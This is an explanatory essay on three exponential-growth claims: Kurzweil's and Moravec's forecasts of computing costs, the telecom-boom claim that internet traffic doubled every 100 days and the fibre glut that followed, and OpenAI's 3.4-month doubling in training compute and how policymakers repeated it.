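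| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months | 14 months |

Nordhaus's data support Kurzweil on one point. Computing became cheaper very quickly for two decades before Moore wrote his article, so the trend does not depend on the integrated circuit. But the data contain a sharp break around 1944, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Moravec's chart shows a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. He warned that data from before 1945 are crude, with estimates differing by up to a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference. After the break, the doubling time lengthened for four decades before it shortened, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

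Later figures fit the formula less well. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022. From 2015 to 2022, the cost of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, fell 8 percent a year. The paper's rates are base-10 logarithms, so this means that costs halved about every 3.7 years. For ordinary processors the average rate was 1.4 percent, a halving time of about 21 years, and costs rose on one of the four benchmarks. Kurzweil's formula requires a doubling time of less than a year by then. The move to GPUs resembles the change of paradigm he had predicted, but it slowed the decline in progress without restoring the old speed.

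### Objections and replies

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who also funded a brain-research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the step from hardware to intelligence. They argued that human-level AI needs software, and that the software needs a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they thought that understanding unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration of science. They instead expected a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding the brain makes the next one harder.

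Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil had already addressed complexity in 2001, when he wrote that the human genome holds about a billion bytes, mostly redundant, so the brain's initial design takes up only about 100 million bytes, the size of a word-processing program. This limits how long the design can be, but a short design can still be very hard to find or to understand.

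In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), the physicist Theodore Modis accused Kurzweil of neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of data and estimates of uncertainty. His main argument, made in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), was that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil had written of a "knee", the point where exponential growth begins to look explosive. Modis argued that the knee must come before the curve has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling, and concluded that only about a tenfold increase could remain after it.

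Kurzweil answered in 2001 that each technology has a ceiling but technological evolution as a whole has no limit that would matter in this century. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a sceptic, granted in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knew his exponentials would not last forever. The dispute is therefore about how high the ceiling is, which neither side measured. Modis's tenfold limit also depends on the knee, but an exponential curve has no knee. The point where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the axis.

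A stronger objection concerns the choice of events. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes how Modis combined milestones in the history of the universe from 13 sources, including his own list, and placed the fastest rate of change around 1990. Kurzweil also plotted milestones, in a log-log chart called "Countdown to Singularity". On The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that such a chart always puts the singularity at about the present. If people remember recent events in more detail, the gaps between listed events shrink in proportion to their distance from the present. The chart then shows a straight line ending in the year it was made, whether that is 1900 or 2000.

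Modis calculated that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole 20th century. AI advanced a great deal in 2025, but the year hardly had more milestones than a century that included the aeroplane, antibiotics and the computer. His own alternative, that change would soon begin to slow, does not look much more accurate.

Moore did not accept the extension either. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report on the singularity, he called himself a sceptic and answered "never" when asked when it would happen. He argued that human evolution had produced more than intellect, and he did not see how even intellectually superior machines would match people's use of their hands and bodies.

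### The dates against late 2026

Kurzweil's hardware dates were too early. He expected IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer to perform 10^15 calculations per second by 2005 and a supercomputer to match a brain by 2010. Nordhaus reported that the largest supercomputer in November 2006, Blue Gene/L, ran at 2.8 × 10^14 calculations per second. At the 87 percent yearly growth Nordhaus measured for the top machines, they would have reached the speed Kurzweil estimated for a brain in 2013.

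Whether Kurzweil's prediction of a brain for $1,000 in 2023 came true depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia launched its RTX 4090 graphics card in 2022 at about $1,600 and rates it at roughly 82 trillion operations per second. That is about 50 trillion for $1,000, or 1/400 of what the prediction requires. But Kurzweil had assumed that neural-network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, which would reduce the shortfall to at most a factor of four. The card reached half of Moravec's lower target eight years before his deadline, though AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* cautions that Moravec's MIPS are not directly comparable to such operations.

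Some of Kurzweil's predictions about everyday technology failed outright. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he wrote that computers would "disappear" by 2009, with glasses and contact lenses projecting images directly onto the retina.

His predictions about language have held up much better. In 2001 he wrote that by the 2010s computers would read and model what they had read, and could then read all of the world's literature. A version of this came true a few years late, with language models that learn from enormous collections of text. Their developers trained large neural networks, one of the routes Kurzweil had listed, though he preferred scanning brains. They did not wait for the detailed understanding that Allen and Greaves thought would probably be necessary.

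Moravec misjudged who would pay to develop AI. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when "inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI companies now spend far more than that on training a single model, because they can copy it for millions of users. Moravec had noted that machines, unlike animals, can copy what they learn.

He was closer on the order of events. He pictured computers as a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. The flood had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving, and he expected it to cover locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another half century. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system wrote computer-checked proofs for three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since proved research-level theorems. AI is further behind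 in physical skill, the part Moore doubted.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 an AI would be able to do everything a person can. That date looks far less eccentric than it once did, because general-purpose models already write software and prove theorems. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, has bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no computer will pass for human before 2030, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity will be harder to judge, because he described it as a billionfold increase in "effective intelligence", which nobody knows how to measure.

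## "Internet traffic doubles every 100 days": a network operator's figure in the telecom boom

During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, investors and officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim was based on about two years of real growth, and almost no data was published after that.

Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation paid for the internet's backbone, the long-distance links between regional networks, and measured the traffic on it. Private operators then took over, and many treated their traffic figures as trade secrets. Market analysts based their estimates on incomplete and sometimes inaccurate data, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, wrote in 2001 that there had been "no real data since 1995".

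### Two years of real growth

Backbone traffic doubled every year in the early 1990s and reached about 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month in December 1994. Over the next two years it grew about 100-fold, which is 6.6 doublings, or one every 110 days, so the 100-day figure was nearly right for 1995 and 1996. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a Wall Street Journal article of September 2002, Dreazen credited this growth to web browsers and flat-rate pricing, which turned a tool of scientists and academics into a consumer service. After 1996, growth slowed to about one doubling a year.

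The figure came from UUNET, one of the largest backbone operators and a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. By Dreazen's account, it first appeared formally in a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, a company that sold software for storing copies of popular web pages close to their readers. The paper quoted Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist, saying "the capacity crunch is real", and estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. A shortage of capacity was good for both companies' business.

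### Capacity and traffic

O'Dell's later statements were mostly about capacity. In *The future of the Internet*, a talk at Stanford, O'Dell (2000) explained that UUNET measured capacity by multiplying the speed of each link by its length. The unit was one mile of an OC12 line, which carries 622 million bits per second. By this measure, he said, the network's capacity "sort of doubles every four months or so".

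His slides support his account. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) reproduces their figures for UUNET's US network: 5,281 OC12-miles in mid-1997, 38,485 a year later and 268,794 in mid-1999. The network grew about sevenfold each year, doubling every 4.2 months.

But O'Dell also told the Stanford audience that UUNET had grown a millionfold between 1993 and 1999 and should plan to grow by as much or more in the next five years. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory and later at the University of Minnesota, worked backwards from that rate. At ten times a year, UUNET would have had about five OC12-miles in mid-1994, equal to roughly 2,000 miles of the 1.5-megabit lines common at the time, which is too short to cross the United States once. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* includes a similar calculation with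 eightfold growth, which gives UUNET an eighth of a mile at the end of 1994. Odlyzko counted seven years of growth instead of six, and the correct answer of about one mile is also implausible.

In November 2000, O'Dell tried to clear up the confusion in an email that reached the mailing list of NANOG (2000), the North American Network Operators' Group. Traffic entering the network was doubling every year, he wrote, and to carry it UUNET's capacity had to double about every four months. He added, "I can't speak for others". He called this a simple result from graph theory, but it needs more than that. The capacity a network needs, in his units, is

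traffic × average distance travelled ÷ share of capacity in use

If traffic doubles each year and capacity has to grow eightfold, then the distance traffic travels divided by utilisation must quadruple. Distance cannot keep growing at that rate because the size of the Earth limits it. Utilisation was falling, but much more slowly than that in published figures. On the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, capacity grew 165 percent a year and traffic 88 percent, so capacity per unit of traffic rose by about 40 percent a year.

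In a message to NANOG (2010), Odlyzko concluded that from 1997 to 2001 O'Dell and John Sidgmore, the WorldCom executive in charge of its internet business, had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET alone. At a conference in May 1998, Sidgmore said fairly explicitly that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly. When Bob Lucky, another industry insider, then asked him about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither man seems to have noticed the difference.

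Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, told the Washington Post in September 2000 that "Internet usage has doubled every three months" over the previous five years. People familiar with the company told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom conceded in 2002 that traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days, but denied misleading anyone on purpose.

### Into policy and finance

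The US Commerce Department included the claim in *The Emerging Digital Economy* in April 1998. On page 8 it wrote that UUNET "estimates that Internet traffic doubles every 100 days", but on page 2 it stated the doubling as fact, without mentioning UUNET. An endnote defined traffic as the total number of bits going across the network, so readers could not have guessed that capacity was involved.

The endnotes in the department's report cite Inktomi's white paper for both sentences, and one adds that the data came from UUNET. TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* instead gives the source as a December 1997 phone interview with John Osborn of the market research firm JD Power, probably because the blogger matched the sentence to the wrong note. On the same page as its unqualified statement, the department warned that the internet was so new that "reliable economy-wide statistics are hard to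 find".

Others repeated the number without the warning. The Associated Press reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said". A month later, a columnist for The Newtown Bee, a Connecticut newspaper, picked out the sentence as the one-liner that had stuck (*Internet Info for Real People*, 1998). Commerce officials used it in speech after speech, according to TaoSecurity, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, repeated it. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for either agency, so what was presented as a government finding about the whole internet was one company's estimate.

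Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, wrote in *You Say You Want a Revolution* (2000) that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. By then the real burst of growth had been over for more than two years. In the same year James Crowe, head of the fibre network company Level 3, told financial analysts at a meeting on its third-quarter results that the supply of US fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. As proof he cited a doubling "every three or fours months", according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*. If he had been right, Level 3 could have expected high prices for years.

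The London Internet Exchange is a site where networks pass traffic to one another. In March 2000 its chair, Keith Mitchell, said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, but the exchange's website showed that doubling took about twice as long.

### Odlyzko's arithmetic

Odlyzko refuted the claim without secret data. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year. From the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, traffic would have grown by a factor of 16^6, or about 17 million, from the 15 terabytes a month that the National Science Foundation had measured to about 250 million terabytes a month. Odlyzko generously assumed 500 million internet users worldwide, each of whom would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second of backbone traffic around the clock, enough for reasonably good video.

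Most people at the time had modems that could transmit at most 28,000 bits per second. They used them for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected, which comes to roughly 200 bits per second over the whole day. The same method works for the other versions of the claim:

| Doubling time | Growth, end of 1994 to end of 2000 | Traffic per user around the clock (bits per second) |
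|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 million-fold | 1,500,000 |
| 100 days | 3.9 million-fold | 360,000 |
| 4 months | 262,000-fold | 24,000 |
| Odlyzko's estimates | 1,200- to 2,100-fold | 120 to 210 |

Odlyzko called the four-month version "only slightly less absurd". It requires 1/64 as much traffic per user, but that is still more than 100 times what a typical modem user sent and received. Some users had fast connections at work or university, though most of those links ran at 1.5 million bits per second or less, shared by a whole institution.

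He tested the claim about capacity the same way. At the end of 1994 the backbone had slightly more capacity than two 45-megabit-per-second links across the continent. Multiplying that by 17 million gives more than 600,000 coast-to-coast links of 2.5 gigabits per second, far more than all the existing fibre could carry.

### How Coffman and Odlyzko estimated the traffic

The claim was easier to disprove than to replace with a better estimate. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, a colleague at AT&T, published their first estimates in October 1998, in *The size and growth rate of the internet*. They had good public measurements for 1990 to 1994. Their figures for later years were extrapolated, in Odlyzko's words, "from limited evidence". They put traffic at about 1,500 terabytes a month in December 1996, 2,500 to 4,000 a year later and 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000. By "doubling each year" they meant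 any annual growth between 70 and 150 percent.

Part of the evidence came from institutions that did publish their traffic. The best example was SWITCH, the Swiss network, whose traffic grew steadily by 88 percent a year from May 1996 to February 2001. Coffman and Odlyzko also looked for contradictions in the companies' statements. In an interview from early 1998, Sidgmore said that WorldCom's internet revenue was doubling every year while the bandwidth of UUNET's links grew tenfold. UUNET had not cut its prices recently, so its revenue should have grown much faster if its customers had been buying ten times as much service.

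The weakness of this method is that universities and research networks may not grow like the consumer internet. Some other estimates were higher. The consulting firm RHK put growth at about 200 percent a year. According to Caslon's guide to networks, Lawrence Roberts, one of the internet's founders, claimed in early 2001 that traffic was growing fourfold a year and expected that to last until 2008. Vint Cerf, another founder and by then a WorldCom executive, thought 80 to 100 percent a year more likely. Even Roberts's figure means a doubling every six months, not every 100 days. The US Justice Department probably had the most complete statistics, collected when it examined a proposed merger of WorldCom and Sprint, but they were not public.

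Later evidence supports the lower estimates. Replying to Odlyzko's 2010 query to NANOG, the engineer Dorian Kim reported that one large network's trans-Pacific traffic had doubled every 13.1 months on average between 2000 and 2010.

SWITCH's data also bear on the belief that new capacity creates its own demand, which made the 100-day claim seem safe. When the network tripled the capacity of its congested transatlantic link at the end of 1998, traffic grew slightly faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate. When it expanded the link almost fivefold in 2000, traffic growth did not speed up. Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling because chip makers who believed in it could build the chips that kept it true. Telecom companies that believed in the 100-day doubling could build the networks, but they depended on their customers for the traffic.

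### Why the correction changed little

Six months after the Commerce Department's report came out, Coffman and Odlyzko criticised its claim in print. Level 3, UUNET and Hundt were still repeating versions of the claim two years later.

In *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences*, the paper he circulated with his 2010 query, Odlyzko argued that gullibility is the main cause of bubbles. He wrote that business and technology leaders first lost their grasp of compound interest and then the ability "to distinguish 2 from 10". These numbers refer to claims by two companies. The fibre company Global Crossing spoke of twofold yearly growth and WorldCom of tenfold, a gap that Odlyzko's *Technology manias* (2008) listed among the warning signals of the bubble. He proposed an objective index of gullibility to warn of bubbles, though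 he expected it to miss some and to raise false alarms.

The replies he collected from network engineers in *summary on Internet traffic growth myths* suggest other reasons. People who had joined the industry late, especially at small companies, tended to believe the claim because their own traffic was exploding. One reported 1,000-fold growth in two years. Veterans at large operators could see how much traffic they exchanged with UUNET, and they also heard from suppliers and salespeople. By the late 1990s they were sure the figure was false and described UUNET's statements with phrases like "blowing smoke".

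Few of them spoke up. Some did not want to criticise a member of a small professional group in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity, a backbone operator, decided not to contradict the figure because that might suggest Genuity was losing market share. Others found the claim useful, since an engineer whose network was believed to be growing that fast did not have to defend every request for money.

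Odlyzko met the same problem in his own company. AT&T's internet service, WorldNet, was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Some customers noticed that AT&T's own researchers had estimated that it only doubled, and at the end of 2000 WorldNet's managers, who had never heard of his work with Coffman, called him in. He persuaded them that the lower figure was right, but many at the meeting seemed disappointed. AT&T's internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the lower figure meant that the company was gaining market share, and its apparent loss of share had been a good argument for more resources.

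These are memories from ten years later, from people answering a query that already called the claim a myth. The veterans may also have been less silent than Odlyzko concluded. In December 2000 Sean Donelan told the NANOG list that its members had discussed the number extensively when it first came out, and had decided that people were taking O'Dell's remark out of context. Still, the replies make gullibility less convincing as a full explanation. Many investors were gullible, but the people best placed to correct them knew better and had reasons to keep quiet. Odlyzko's term "information viscosity" is more accurate, because the information existed but moved slowly.

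### Empty fibre

By Odlyzko's figures, US companies increased their long-distance fibre fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, equipment that sends many colours of light through one strand increased each strand's capacity 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

Odlyzko named two mistakes behind this. Companies assumed astronomical growth for the internet, and they then applied that rate to the entire long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet accounted for only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth. Applying the growth rates that he and Coffman estimated in 1998 to each part of the network gives his fourfold figure:

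| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and other data networks | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even the 500-fold increase in capacity would have left a shortage. Building capacity was therefore rational for anyone who believed the claim.

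Companies worldwide laid 100 million miles of fibre in two years at a cost of $35 billion, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. By 2002 only 2.7 percent of US fibre was in use. That percentage exaggerates the waste, because companies usually bury spare strands while they have the ground open. Odlyzko's comparison of traffic with capacity is a better measure. All US backbone traffic in 2002 averaged about 300 gigabits per second, and a single fibre with the best equipment could carry 800.

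Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 percent in each of two years. Global Crossing, XO Communications, 360networks and WorldCom all went bankrupt. Level 3 lost more than 95 percent of its share value but survived with $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett. Odlyzko put US investment in the telecom bubble at about $150 billion, or 1.5 percent of GDP, and judged that about $100 billion spent on long-haul fibre was wasted. In a statement to The Economist, which TaoSecurity quotes, he added another $50 billion for unnecessary networks in other parts of the world. The magazine reported that many estimates of the total loss were around $1 trillion.

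### How much of the bust to blame on the claim

Odlyzko told Dreazen that the figure was "the myth that justified all of the other excesses". Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, doubted that it mattered so much, since nobody had forced companies to build so many redundant networks. He compared blaming the people who came up with it to blaming "the guy who fired the starting pistol" for the deaths of Olympic sprinters.

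There were certainly other causes. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) listed easy money and deregulation alongside ambitious forecasts. Cities had opened their streets to any company, and companies that paid $1 million a mile or more for city networks ran out of money before they could connect customers, who were often only yards away. Fordahl's *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (2002) reported that some analysts doubted there was a glut and faulted new carriers for seeking growth at any cost. Scott Cleland, an investment analyst, told Congress in *Global Crossing's Bankruptcy* (2002) that the government's competition policies had been deflationary and that the system for protecting investors was broken.

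Fraud mattered mostly at the end of the boom. WorldCom's accounting irregularities totaled more than $7.4 billion, and Odlyzko thought creative accounting had delayed the financial collapse by about a year, to 2002. The accounting kept money flowing to a company whose networks were already too large.

Global Crossing's bankruptcy is evidence against putting most of the blame on the 100-day figure. The company claimed only that traffic was doubling every year, which was close to Odlyzko's estimate, yet it failed months before WorldCom. A company with the right forecast could still fail if a dozen rivals were building for the wrong one, or if it had borrowed too much. Better fibre equipment would also have created a surplus by itself, because it increased the capacity of the old cables 100-fold while demand grew only fourfold. The 100-day claim probably had its greatest effect in helping companies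 raise money. Deregulation let them enter the market and cheap capital paid for construction, but neither gave investors a reason to expect that customers would fill a dozen national networks.

Odlyzko thought the claim had also done technical harm. Engineers put effort into designing elaborate systems to ration capacity, which operators would need if demand were always going to outrun supply. But users wanted fast response, which comes from links that are mostly idle.

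Odlyzko also gave the claim some credit. One of his correspondents recalled that it pushed equipment makers and local phone companies to work harder in 1995 and 1996, when it was true. Later it made many people see that the internet would not grow like the telephone network, whose traffic rose about 10 percent a year. Carriers were still selling capacity on undersea cables under 25-year contracts, and a customer whose traffic doubled yearly would need eight times as much after three years. Odlyzko noted that the true growth rate, though it sounded much less dramatic, was enough to show this too.

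## Training compute: OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling and the thresholds in law

UUNET's 100-day doubling was hard to check because almost nobody outside the company could see its traffic. When OpenAI published a doubling time for training compute in May 2018, it also published its calculations, so anyone could repeat them. But six weeks later Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left out several of the figure's caveats in testimony to Congress. By late 2023 governments had also started using compute to decide which AI models to regulate.

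### Counting operations

OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, plotted 15 AI systems from 2012 to 2017 in *AI and compute*. The series starts with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, and peaks with AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, or about 10^20 operations.

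Where it could, OpenAI counted the operations directly. AlexNet's designers showed their network 1.2 million images, 90 times each. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion steps of multiplying and adding, and each step is two operations. Training costs three times as much as a single pass, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to adjust it. The total is

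1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

or about 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. (OpenAI printed 0.0054, probably from less rounded inputs.)

If a paper left out those details, OpenAI worked from the hardware. AlexNet ran for five to six days on two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. Real programs rarely keep a chip fully busy, so OpenAI assumed that they used a third of that capacity:

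2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 operations

For AlexNet the two methods agree within a few percent, but for a later project that searched through 12,800 network designs they give 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. The estimate for Google's translation system also includes a guess. Google had trained the production version on far more data than the version in its paper, which meant 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI multiplied the compute for the paper's version by 32, the geometric mean of that range.

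Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, more than 300,000 times AlexNet's total. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, which over the 61 months between the two systems gives a doubling time of 3.4 months. Errors within OpenAI's margin, a factor of two or three, hardly change this result. If both estimates were wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

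The choice of systems matters much more. In an appendix, OpenAI listed important results that had needed little compute, including the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models are based. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 16 times as much as AlexNet and one 20,000th as much as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI was right to leave it off a chart of the largest training runs, but the curve therefore does not show how much compute an important advance in AI requires.

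### Limits and advocacy in one post

OpenAI had warned that past trends could not show how long this one would last or "what will happen while it continues". It expected cost to end the growth eventually, but thought that limit was far off. The hardware for the largest training runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. OpenAI concluded that nobody should be confident that the trend would stop soon. It was only warning against ruling out further growth, but many readers probably took this as a forecast.

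OpenAI then argued in the post that even a "reasonable potential" for rapid gains in ability made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use at once. This argument doesn't need a confident forecast, since people buy insurance against events they consider unlikely. But it does need evidence that more compute leads to greater ability, and OpenAI offered only the observation that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" within many current domains.

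In 2019 OpenAI added data going back to 1959 and found that the compute behind prominent results had doubled about every two years before 2012, although it aimed only for the right order of magnitude in the older estimates. The booms and busts in AI funding were hardly visible in the data. These findings seem to contradict an article by Moravec that OpenAI recommended in a footnote, in which he wrote that AI researchers had been stuck at roughly the same computing power for 30 years. OpenAI counted only systems that learn from data, so the two accounts probably describe different research.

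In the addendum, OpenAI was still "very uncertain about the future of compute usage", but it suggested that policymakers consider giving academic AI research more money because some of it was becoming expensive. It had already made the same case to Congress that year. This request had a firmer basis than the 2018 call for action because it depended on costs that had already risen, not on further growth.

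### Six weeks from the post to Congress

On 17 May 2018, the day after OpenAI published its post, the technology site Synced ran the headline *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*. (OpenAI later changed its figure from 3.5 to 3.4 months.) The headline was about AI as a whole, but OpenAI had measured only the largest training runs. The article did mention the largest models.

In VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (25 June 2018), Brockman described a doubling of training compute every 3.5 months and a 300,000-fold increase over "the past six years". These numbers are inconsistent, because six years at that rate would give about 1.6-million-fold growth. The 300,000-fold rise took only about five years.

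The next day Brockman testified at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees. His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, has a section called "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. After giving the doubling time, Brockman wrote, "We expect this trend to continue." According to Carey, Brockman told the committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for the next five years, using only proven hardware.

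The post had said only that the trend might last "several more years" if the economic incentives were strong enough. The written testimony's account of the trend omits the post's caveats about cost and about relying on past trends. Brockman did acknowledge that nobody yet knew whether more compute would be enough to produce AGI.

At the hearing, Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why Brockman saw faster progress in AI than the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. IPWatchdog (2018) reported that he replied with the compute figure, which measures an input to AI rather than progress in the technology itself. Brockman was better placed than a journalist or a lobbyist to recognise the difference, because the organisation he led had described compute as one of three inputs, alongside algorithms and data.

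AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. People already knew what AI systems could do, so if the compute behind them had grown much faster than people thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought. Growth that fast was also harder to sustain. The essay compared AI with drug development, where spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed steady.

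The better reading depends on whether ability rises smoothly with compute or jumps once a system passes some level, such as the compute of a human brain. The OpenAI data contain no evidence about which is true, and AI Impacts concluded only that people should not be quick to read the data as a sign of dramatically more capable systems.

Policy documents kept repeating the 3.4-month doubling after the trend had ended. In January 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI and Compute*, a paper with the same main title as OpenAI's. In it, Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote that the doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". This contradicts their own figures. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the paper's trendline predicted 20,000. A line through AlexNet and AlphaGo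 Zero would have predicted nearly a million. GPT-3 came 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used about twice as much compute, which is one doubling in a period when the trend required nine.

A newer rate, a doubling every six months, spread in the same way. A March 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stated that training compute was doubling at that rate and had grown ten billionfold from 2010 to 2022. Doubling every six months for 12 years gives only 17-million-fold growth. The larger figure probably compares the smallest early model with the largest late one, while the doubling time is based on a trend line through all the models. Unlike Brockman, CNAS (2024) kept the most important qualification, that the growth was unsustainable.

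### What the trend would have cost

Carey, writing as a guest on the AI Impacts site two weeks after the hearing, calculated how long anyone could afford the trend. Compute was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the largest experiment would cost ten times more every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, so a company that could spend $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, on one experiment would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government that spent 1 percent of US GDP would reach its limit in five or six years. If new chips made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend might last ten years in all.

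Carey mistook the number of years per tenfold increase for the number of tenfold increases per year. The correct range for costs is tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his dates forward by three to six months. His conclusion that Brockman's five years was a "bold prediction" still holds, because companies would have run out of money before the five years were up.

He also calculated how much computing the trend would reach before it ended. The published estimates he used for the computing power needed to simulate a brain had a median of 10^18 operations per second, 50 times Kurzweil's figure. Running such a simulation for the 18 years of a human childhood would take about 5.7 × 10^26 operations. If the trend held, the largest training run would pass that amount within 3.5 years, around the start of 2022.

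The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Training runs reached the compute Carey had in mind about three and a half years late. No developer has met Carey's condition that the AI learn as efficiently as a person. Grok 4 learned from far more text than any child sees.

Lohn and Musser made a similar calculation in 2022 with rental prices for Google's AI chips. At $450 per petaflop/s-day, GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million, which they called a conservative estimate. They then extended the trendline:

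| Date on the trendline | Cost of the largest training run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | more than $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | more than US GDP | |

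Cheaper chips barely change these dates. If the price of computing halved every four years, the cost of the largest run would double every 3.7 months instead of every 3.4, and it would pass GDP in November 2026. If the price halved every two years, the cost would pass GDP in May 2027.

Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest and thought it might already have broken, which it had. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, after about ten between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3 cost a tiny fraction of what Google or Amazon could have paid in 2020. Cost would have ended the trend eventually, as OpenAI had written, but cannot explain why the trend ended so early.

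The CSET paper was less accurate about what would follow. It forecast that progress would depend more on better algorithms and less on growing compute, and it advised policymakers against simply outspending rivals on computing power. A later CSET report, *Scaling AI*, found that growth at the very top was slowing and suggested diminishing returns as the reason. Growth did slow, but it was still extraordinarily fast by the standards of almost any other industry.

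### Why later estimates are lower

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute founded in 2021, keeps a public database of AI models and the compute used to train them. For its 2024 update, Epoch used three times as many compute estimates as in its 2022 study and fitted the growth rate in several ways.

The results appear in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, next to OpenAI's figure:

| Estimate | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
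|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 selected large runs | 2012–2017 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any time | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest, without the big AlphaGo models | after 2018 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest, with them | after 2018 | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months |
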